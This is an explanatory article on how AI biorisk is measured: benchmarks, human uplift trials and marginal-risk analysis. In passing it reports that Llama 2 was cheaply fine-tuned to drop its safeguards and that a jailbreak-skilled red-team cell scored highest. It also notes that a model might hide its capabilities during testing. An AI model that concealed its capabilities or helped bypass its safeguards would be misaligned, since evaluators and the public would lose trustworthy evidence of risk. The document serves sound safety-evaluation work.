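# Dangerous AI capability and marginal uplift: what a model can do compared with what it adds

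## What is the difference between what a model can do and what it adds?

AI companies and government institutes test large language models for knowledge and skills that could help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattacks. High scores on these tests are easy to misread, because a model can be very good at a dangerous task and still add little to what its user could already do. Suppose someone asks a chatbot a factual question about a dangerous pathogen, and it answers correctly. The same answer is in a virology textbook at the nearest university library. The exchange shows that the model can supply hazardous information, but not that it brought the person any closer to doing harm than the library would have.

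Absolute capability is what a model, or a person using it, can do on a dangerous task, regardless of what could be done without the model. The baseline is the set of resources that a researcher assumes the person has without the model, such as internet search. Marginal uplift is how much access to the model improves the person's performance over what they could do with those resources alone. Marginal risk is how much the model's availability increases expected harm.

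In the library case, the model's absolute capability on that one question is as high as it can be, but the uplift depends on who is asking. It is close to zero for a biology student with a library card and a free afternoon, but may be large for someone who has no training, only an hour, and no idea where to look.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* recounts that early sceptics doubted a chatbot could give bad actors anything a search engine did not. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told the outlet that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting the information already synthesized and having to hunt for the pieces, probably without success. The two sides disagree about how often people succeed with a search engine alone, which can't be determined just from knowing that the information is public.

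The word "uplift" can be confusing because organizations use it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means a change in performance from one model version to the next. OpenAI's usage concerns absolute capability, since it doesn't involve human performance. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) add that the term is a misnomer because some studies find no improvement from AI access, so measured uplift can be zero or negative.

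### Two ways to write uplift

An uplift figure means little until its author has stated the actor, the task and the baseline. With those fixed, one can write it as a difference:

uplift = P(success with model and baseline resources) − P(success with baseline resources)

or as a ratio:

risk ratio = P(success with model and baseline resources) ÷ P(success with baseline resources)

("Risk ratio" is a term from medicine, where the "risk" is the chance of whatever outcome the study counts. In an uplift trial that outcome is a participant completing the task, so the name has nothing to do with risk to the public.)

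A report needs both, as some invented figures show:

| Success with baseline resources | Success with model added | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 |
| 20% | 100% | 80 points | 5 |
| 50% | 50.4% | 0.4 points | about 1.01 |

A "fivefold rise" could mean that five people in 1,000 succeed where one did before, or that all 1,000 succeed where 200 did. The difference in success rates alone can also mislead, because a gain of 0.4 percentage points is a fivefold rise if one person in 1,000 succeeded before, but is hardly noticeable if half did.

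Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the primary metric. They argue that it is easy to grasp and, because it has no units, allows comparison between tasks scored in accuracy, speed or quality points. But the baseline success rate limits how high the ratio can go. They suggest planning trials around the smallest effect of safety concern and give a ratio of 5 as an example, yet if more than a fifth of people succeed with baseline resources, no model can reach 5, even if everyone who has it succeeds. With quality points, the ratio also depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 20 to 40 points is a ratio of 2, but if everyone's score were 20 points higher, the same improvement would be a ratio of 1.5.

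If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That is sensible if the task is impossible without the model, but a trial cannot easily show this. If 30 people try without the model and all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

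### How a human uplift trial works

A person cannot attempt the same task afresh both with and without the model, so nobody can observe both probabilities for one person. A human uplift trial compares groups instead. The researchers recruit people who resemble the actor of concern, often novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field (each study sets its own cutoff). They randomly assign each participant to one of two arms. The control arm has only the baseline resources, while the other arm has the same resources plus the model. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time. Graders score the work without knowing which arm it came from, and the researchers compare the results.

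Random assignment means that keen or skilled people end up concentrated in one arm only by chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance could produce. Blinded grading prevents graders who expect AI-assisted work to be better from marking it generously. But participants will nearly always know which arm they are in, because they can tell whether they are using a conversational model. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 of them, that some of the measured effect may therefore come from what participants expect AI to do for them.

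Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Because the safeguards were off, trials like these measure what the model could add, which may be much more than an ordinary customer would get from it.

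Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers also include a condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, they cannot tell whether the person and the model achieved something together or the person merely passed on the model's output.

Researchers usually report the result as a risk ratio with a 95% interval. Suppose 50 people work in each arm, and 5 succeed without the model and 10 with it. The ratio is 2 and the difference is 10 percentage points, but the standard 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 0.7 to 5.4. If researchers ran the same trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no uplift but doesn't prove it, and this one is also compatible with a fivefold rise. With 500 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval shrinks to about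 1.5 to 2.7, which excludes 1. Most trials are closer in size to the smaller example. The median sample was 110 people among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

Researchers disagree about how strong the statistical evidence should be. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern at the 5% significance level. They would let a developer claim safety only after showing that the effect falls within bounds set in advance. *Principles and Guidelines* instead calls for a p-value below 0.005 for novel claims, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for these studies in favour of a rich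 description of how AI changes what people do.

The 0.005 threshold seems better suited to a journal than to a release decision. In the example with 50 people per arm, even a tripling from 5 successes to 15 would not meet it. Description can explain why a model helps, but someone who must decide on safeguards also needs to know how much it helps. Much of the disagreement matters less if a trial reports the size of the effect and its interval, since readers can then apply their own thresholds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence that states the population, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the outcome, the comparison and the study period. It advises suspecting any claim that does not fit the template.

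Even a large trial can be wrong in ways that its confidence interval doesn't reflect. Members of the control group may secretly use AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug elsewhere. Some researchers hand out restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end so that participants who broke the rules will admit it. People in the model group may not yet know how to use the model. Another expert expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to get little uplift, but possibly a good deal six months later. Both problems tend to make uplift look smaller than it is. A developer may also update the model partway through the study. And because a trial has to pick one route to the harmful outcome, a finding of no uplift doesn't rule out uplift on other routes.

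### Where the marginal-risk framing came from

The idea of judging a model by the risk it adds took its current form in a debate about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or cut off a user. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards by further training. Governments were starting to take an interest in the decision to release weights in 2023, when a US executive order told the Department of Commerce to report to the President on the benefits and risks of open models.

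The evidence then on offer did not settle much. Critics of open release could point to studies in which open models gave accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and defenders could reply that the information was already on the internet. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called the marginal risk, relative to closed models or to existing technology, the critical question. A larger group developed this into a method the following February. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted threat modelling, a practice from computer security, into six steps:

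1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, with what resources.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, both technical (spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that risk and those defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia only duplicates a risk that was already there.
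5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The baseline for the comparison in step 4 can be today's tools, a closed model or something else, and people disagree about which to use.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to open models in two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but an open model tuned for the purpose lets a non-expert produce them of a specific person, and nobody can withdraw the models already in circulation. The judgment about software vulnerabilities dates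 from February 2024. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that rising capability would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, so it holds only as long as those assumptions do.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The exception was the study on child sexual abuse material, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to a US government consultation. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but is not enough on its own to show added risk. They also acknowledged that the framework does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks and cannot deal with threats that nobody has thought of.

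The use of terms like "marginal uplift" has spread faster than the practice of comparing models with existing alternatives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing open releases against existing tools and proprietary models, and reports that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

### Three claims that people confuse

In public arguments about dangerous models, people often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model is capable, that it helps a particular person, and that it raises the risk to the public.

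Evidence of capability comes from the model's output. Vaccaro and colleagues note that when Google assessed the weapons risk of an early Gemini model, it asked domain experts whether the model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. That is a fair test of the answers, but nobody in the exercise tried to use them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting such tests, treats benchmarks and human uplift studies as different kinds of evaluation.

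A model helps a person if they are more likely to succeed with it than without it, and even a very capable model may not do that. The person may not know what to ask, may fail to tell a good answer from a bad one, may lack the manual skill to act on it, or may already have had the information. The benefit also depends on the person, since textbook-level advice adds nothing for a virologist but may help a novice a lot.

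A claim about risk to the public needs all of this, plus some idea of how many people would try, what else stands in their way and which defences would stop them. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, so skill alone evidently does not produce attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about people who have the motive but lack the skill, and a trial with volunteers cannot show how many of them there are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

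## What does a high score on a dangerous-capability benchmark show?

Much of the public evidence that models can do dangerous things comes from benchmarks. A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that scores a model on knowledge or skill useful for causing serious harm. Grading is usually automatic, so developers can run the same test on every new model and compare the results. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three benchmarks that developers used most differ a good deal in difficulty and in how closely they relate to weapons.

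### What the main biology benchmarks contain

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the most like a school exam of these benchmarks. It has 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and consultants worked out ways a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions that such an attacker might run into. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. Publishing dangerous questions would be a hazard, so the writers asked about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it or closely related topics.

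Li and colleagues also intended the benchmark to test methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge after training. Ho and Berg suspect this is why many of the questions read like a science quiz and have little to do with practical laboratory work.

LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful assistant to a biologist. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and its designers did not set out to measure anything dangerous. For the protocol questions, they put an error into a published protocol, described the failed experiment that would result and asked how to fix the procedure. Ho and Berg doubt that invented errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

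The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with other researchers, is much harder. Virologists with a PhD or close to one wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right answer one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten.

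Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. The writers also tried to choose problems that a web search would not solve. They focused on methods that could be misused but left out overtly hazardous material. Ho and Berg consider this test substantially more informative about real risk than the other two, because its questions concern the practical work of producing a virus.

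Experts also find the benchmark hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safety testing of the company's current flagship model, cites SecureBio's results for 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

### How fast models passed the experts

In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology benchmarks. By mid-2025, according to Ho and Berg, they had clearly passed the experts on most of them and were approaching full marks. A benchmark has saturated when the best models all score so close to the top that their scores don't show which is stronger. WMDP and LAB-Bench had largely saturated by June 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 84.8% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of 400 WMDP questions.

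On the Virology Capabilities Test, models score well above the experts but far below full marks. The first three scores below come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker. The next two come from SecureBio's pre-release tests, including the one in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the last is OpenAI's own.

| Model | Date of release or test | Virology Capabilities Test |
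|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 56% |

The best score rose by 9 points in the four months between o1 and o3, but by only 12 in the next 17 months. Differences between testers may account for a point or two of that. Astra's refusal to answer some questions also affects its score, which is 63% if OpenAI counts every refusal as correct.

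People sometimes confuse passing the experts with saturation. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic had called the virology test saturated in 2025 because its model had beaten the expert average. They thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest score anyone had reported was 43.8% and it would be strange if more than half of such carefully reviewed questions had no right answer. GPT-5.5 did better than every expert who had taken the test and still got nearly half of the questions wrong. (Most of those experts had answered only some of the questions, which makes "every expert" a slightly weaker claim than it sounds.)

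A test's format can affect scores as much as its subject does. OpenAI rewrote 108 of LAB-Bench's protocol questions so that the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. It then gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience, and set its threshold at their 80th percentile score, 54%. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct. The benchmark was largely saturated as multiple choice in 2025, but the written version still leaves room for improvement in 2026, so at least some of the apparent skill seems to have come from recognizing the right answer in a list.

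Test-makers respond to saturation by writing harder tests. In World Class Biology, SecureBio asks open questions on topics that it believes only a handful of specialists in the world know well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio now publishes all its scores on a dashboard, partly to see when a test has stopped being useful.

### Beating an expert is not the same as helping a novice

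Public AI systems may put dangerous capabilities within amateurs' reach, but a high score on the virology test from SecureBio and its partners doesn't show that they do. Many readers drew that conclusion when the test was published. For example, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported that several models outperformed most virologists and warned that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors".

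A benchmark measures how the model does, and the expert baseline measures how experts do, though they aren't the people anyone is worried about helping. Neither measures how novices do with or without the model, so the benchmark can't give their marginal uplift. If novices with a search engine would score 40% on the virology test, o3, at 44%, could have helped them very little. If they would score 5%, it could have helped them a great deal. In both cases, o3 would still score 44% and the experts 22%.

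The comparison does show that the model answers questions of this kind better than the average virologist. This matters because an amateur rarely has a virologist to ask but can ask a model at any time.

The experts' score is also an odd yardstick for competence, because the people who get 22% on this test do virology for a living. They score low partly because the questions are deliberately obscure and the marking is harsh, since one wrong statement out of ten loses all the credit. But working virologists can also ask a colleague, repeat a failed experiment or choose a method they know. Much of what makes them good at their jobs lies outside the test, so a model can outscore them without having those abilities.

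A model that scores high on single questions can still have a high failure rate on a task with many steps. If a project depended on five questions as hard as these, and the model got each right 56% of the time independently of the others, it would get all five right about 5% of the time. The chance of success in a real project would be higher, because most steps are easier than the test questions and people can retry after a failure.

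Experts who spend time with a model can judge whether it is useful, but without a control group this doesn't measure uplift either. SecureBio's biologists questioned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. They concluded that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks that could be misused, though it still needed human input because of its limited judgement. Nobody did the same tasks without the model, so their conclusion is a professional opinion about the quality of its help.

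### Why a low score is better evidence than a high one

When Li and colleagues released the WMDP benchmark, they said that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They added that a high-scoring model isn't necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Ho and Berg similarly argue that poor results on biology benchmarks in general are a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that good results are "highly ambiguous".

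The asymmetry arises because the knowledge is necessary for giving useful help but not sufficient. Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model would substantially help novices. If it would, it must have the knowledge, so you expect it to score high with a probability of 95%. If it would not, it may well have the knowledge anyway, so you put the probability of a high score at 60%. Bayes' rule then gives:

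P(helpful | low score) = (0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 3%

P(helpful | high score) = (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 28%

The low score reduces the probability that the model would help someone from 20% to 3%, whereas the high score only raises it to 28%. A high score is even weaker evidence once the benchmark is saturated and almost every new model does well, whether or not it would help anyone. The chance that a model that wouldn't help anyone scores high then rises from 60% to 95%, and a high score leaves the probability at 20%. Low scores can no longer provide reassurance either, because almost no new models get them.

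A harder test can restore some of this value, so Ho and Berg give the virology test more weight. They think that beating experts on it lends "special credibility" to the claim that models could help an amateur attacker, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions. Overall, they found that the existing tests made such help plausible but did not provide strong evidence for it.

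A low score is reassuring only if a model that could provide real help would almost never score low, and such a model can score low by refusing to answer. OpenAI uses a set of 60 unpublished questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, for which it takes 80% as the expert score. Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The true figure for what the model knows is somewhere in between, and the lower number mainly reflects how OpenAI trained it to behave. Someone who got around the refusals might find the model much more capable than the raw score suggests.

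Weak elicitation can have the same effect. Elicitation is the effort and skill testers put into getting a model's best performance, for example by giving it web search, better instructions or extra training in the subject. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes benchmark scores as typically a lower bound, because a motivated user with time may get more out of a model than a standard test does. SecureBio adds that a model might recognize that it is being tested and conceal what it can do, a problem nobody has conclusively solved. A low score also applies only to the topics tested. Li and colleagues complained that developers' private tests looked at a few specific routes to harm, so a model could fail them all and still help someone along another route.

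### SecureBio's case for benchmarks

Given these problems, one might ask why anybody bothers. SecureBio's answer is that critics compare benchmarks with ideal evidence, when they ought to compare them with the evidence that people could otherwise have had at the time. It ranks the evidence on biological risk from AI in four tiers:

1. Theoretical arguments, including interviews with experts and forecasting exercises. These are cheap and persuaded many people to take the subject seriously, but they do not convince sceptics.
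2. Tests of the model on a computer, from multiple-choice exams to long tasks in simulated research environments.
3. Trials of whether people succeed more often at real laboratory work when they have a model.
4. Actual attacks or near misses that involved AI.

SecureBio regards demonstrations, such as a transcript of one alarming conversation, as a way to present evidence from the second and third tiers, not as a separate tier.

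The argument for the second tier is mostly that benchmarks are cheaper and faster than laboratory trials. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop (WMDP cost over $200,000) and a fraction of that to run on each new model. A laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions, and developers have often released the next generation of models by the time the results are out. SecureBio compares benchmarks to cell experiments in drug development, which come between reasoning about a drug's mechanism and running a full clinical trial.

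SecureBio makes some of the best-known benchmarks, so it has an interest in their reputation, but it is fairly open about their faults. Answers can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Developers may have a reason to hold scores down if high scores trigger stricter rules. The most realistic tests are too dangerous to publish, so outsiders have difficulty checking them. SecureBio also concedes that the connection between scores and potential for harm is poorly understood.

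Its most useful suggestion for improving that understanding is to record in detail how participants in a laboratory trial use the model. Researchers can then see which of the model's mistakes held people back and which of its answers got them past an obstacle, and look for benchmark questions on which models fail or succeed in the same way. SecureBio calls these "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict whether a vaccine will protect people. Researchers could then use the results of a few expensive trials to interpret cheap tests of every new model.

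This seems right to me as a research programme, but until someone finds such correlates, it supports running more trials and doesn't justify inferring uplift from existing scores.

### What happened when novices took the tests

To find out what novices gain on biology benchmarks from using an LLM, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. They defined a novice as anyone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

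Ten people, most of them with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through the question-and-answer tests over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person's results with a model could be compared with their own results without one. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer-based tasks. They usually did one task each, either with models or without them. The time limit was an hour and a half for each virology question and 13 hours for the longest task.

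Participants in the control condition could search the web but had to use a view of Google without its AI summaries. The others could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but they label that interval as one for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with models, or about three and a half times as high (the risk ratio). The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were about four times as high, at roughly 0.21 compared with 0.05. The effect is large on either measure. Novices with models did better than controls on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four for which the researchers had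 expert scores.

The virology test is the clearest example of what happened. The first three scores in the table below come from Zhang and colleagues. The score for a model on its own is o3's score on the full test, as reported by Ho and Berg.

| Who answered | Time per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet only | up to 1.5 hours | 5.1% |
| Virology experts with internet | 15 to 30 minutes | 22.2% |
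| Novices with internet and models | up to 1.5 hours | 27.7% |
| o3 alone | not applicable | 43.8% |

Internet search helped the novices very little. They scored 5.1%, which is below the 6% or so that random guessing would score on the shortest questions, though guessing would score far less on the longest. This supports the test-makers' claim that the answers are hard to look up. It also settles the dispute about search engines for this test, because the public information was of almost no use to people without training.

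Access to models added 22.6 percentage points, for a risk ratio of 5.4. This meets the definition of uplift, on this task and against this baseline. A model that scored 15% would be well below the experts but could still triple what a novice manages alone, so the expert average is the wrong threshold for a developer worried about novices.

The novices still did much worse than the model alone. They could have expected about 44% by pasting each question into o3 and copying its answer. They gained 22.6 points, a little under three-fifths of the 38.7 they could have gained that way. Their choice of model doesn't explain the shortfall. TakeoverBench lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used most, at 38%, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 31%, outscored the novices who had access to it. Models alone also outscored assisted novices on LAB-Bench (60.5% to 42.2%) and on SecureBio's molecular biology test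 (49.2% to 25.3%).

Some of the loss probably came from people overruling good answers from the models. Among participants with models, 83% tried to verify what they were told, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Those who deferred more tended to score higher. But deferring only helps if the model is right more often than the person, and a novice has little way of knowing when it is. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident controls.

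So a benchmark score can overstate what a person gets out of a model, even when the task is the benchmark itself. But a question-and-answer test is also about the easiest task on which to benefit from a model, because the test supplies the question and the possible answers, and the participant only has to pass on the model's choice. A novice with their own project would first have to work out what to ask. When assisted novices outscore virologists here, it is largely because the model does, though the novices don't get its full advantage. Only a laboratory trial can test whether the answers would help at the bench.

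Two of the eight sets did not follow the pattern. The 13-hour virology task was the only one on which models brought no improvement. Controls scored 58% and participants with models 53%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this turned a search for the right literature into an exercise in reading it. If so, the result shows how much the baseline matters, since one well-chosen document may have replaced most of the help the models could give. Mistakes in the instructions and grading also make this result less reliable than the others.

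The other exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 28% on it, compared with 21% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But the gap could also have arisen because some participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

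The study is small, given how much depends on its headline figure. Ten people produced all the results on the question-and-answer tests, and some participants had experience in testing language models, which most novices would not have. The virology scores come from 60 of the test's 322 questions. As in most such trials, all participants knew whether they had a model. The researchers could see model use only on their own platform, although the staff who did the written tests were paid hourly and had little reason to cheat. The experts had at most a third of the novices' time, so the finding that novices beat them would be more convincing if both groups had had the same time limit.

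Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The figure comes from an automated reading of what participants wrote, so it includes people who never mentioned safeguards. The virology test also leaves out overtly hazardous material, the material one would most expect a model to refuse.

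The study used models from 2025, and the best virology score has since risen from 44% to 56%. If novices still got the same share of the available gain, they would now score about 35%. Nobody has checked whether that share stays constant. It could rise as people learn to trust the models, or fall if they find the models' reasoning harder to follow.

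## What did the first trials against internet search find?

Zhang and colleagues could measure what models added because some of their novices worked without a model. The first tests of whether chatbots could help with a biological attack, in 2023, had no such comparison group. RAND and OpenAI soon ran trials that included one, and both reported in January 2024 finding no statistically significant effect.

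### Two demonstrations from 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier demonstration, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might obtain a virus that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and pointed to published laboratory protocols. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

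Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Their account rests on what each group reported at the end of the hour. No group attempted the task without a chatbot, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so the results don't show which of their discoveries needed a chatbot. The paper also gives a reason to expect little uplift at one stage, since the published protocols are so detailed that there is little need for a chatbot to walk anyone through them.

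That October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, reported on a hackathon with 17 participants, who ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants posed as terrorists who were open about their aims and questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest model with public weights. The ordinary version almost always refused, while a version that outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safeguards nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, nobody had enough information to obtain the virus, though one participant came very close.

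Because every participant had both versions and could search the web, the hackathon could measure the effect of removing the safeguards but not what either version added to a search engine. The effect of removing them matters because doing so cost about $200, for a model that cost millions to train. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful, but almost any model would seem helpful compared with one that refuses nearly every question.

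Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that the information was on the internet anyway. They replied that models let a non-expert judge much faster whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. They did not claim that models provide information people can't get elsewhere. Their answer is reasonable, but it is still a claim about uplift, in speed and ease rather than success, and they could have tested it by including a group with only web search.

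Evidence of this kind was influential in the debate over open-weight models. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay from that debate, checks every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models. The best evidence it found was a set of statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see. The rest of the evidence consisted of a single experiment without a control group.

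### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported on a RAND trial that did have an internet-only arm. It was a red-team exercise, in which researchers played the attackers. Twelve teams of three, which RAND called cells, each wrote a plan for a biological attack. The attackers in the four scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company.

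Three cells worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a model the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Mouton and colleagues assigned the cells at random and kept the models anonymous so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products. They aimed to give each cell a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to language models. The cells had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. They could use only English-language sources on the ordinary web.

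Four experts in biology and four in security then graded the plans for biological and operational feasibility. A score of 1 meant that a plan was wholly unworkable and a 9 that it was flawless. The graders scored each plan, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored it again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two grades with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

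A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3, but a plan that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of only 2.2, even though both have an ordinary average of 3. This makes sense for an attack plan, which fails if either half fails.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
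| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than cells without one. If the models made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Neither model made a significant difference on its own.

With four cells in one arm and eight in the other, the trial could have missed quite a lot. Mouton and colleagues put the smallest effect they could have detected at about one point. Their figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the models could have made the plans a good deal worse or added most of a point to scores that averaged about 3.5. They estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times the sample. (Since halving the detectable effect takes four times the sample, twenty times seems nearer the mark.)

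Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack. The scores alone can't support that, but they also read all the chat logs and found no output that gave a cell critical information it could not have found online. No cell, with or without a model, wrote a plan that reached 7, the bottom of the "satisfactory" range. That fits the historical record they cite, in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero.

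Three extra cells, all with access to a model, worked on scenario 3. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third cell was skilled at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer questions it is supposed to refuse. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells. That score is somewhat inflated, because only four experts graded the plan and it skipped the discussion round, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. According to the logs, the cell's result came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature.

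Walsh (2024), who reviewed both January trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, took this to mean that the people on a team probably matter more than whether it has a model. That is a problem for a trial with only four control cells, because one unusual team can shift the whole comparison. The internet-only cell in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and its score made up a quarter of the control average.

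The two low-scoring extra cells were the closest the study had to novices. They did badly even with a model, but RAND ran no comparable cell without one, so their scores don't show whether the model helped them.

### How refusals can hide uplift

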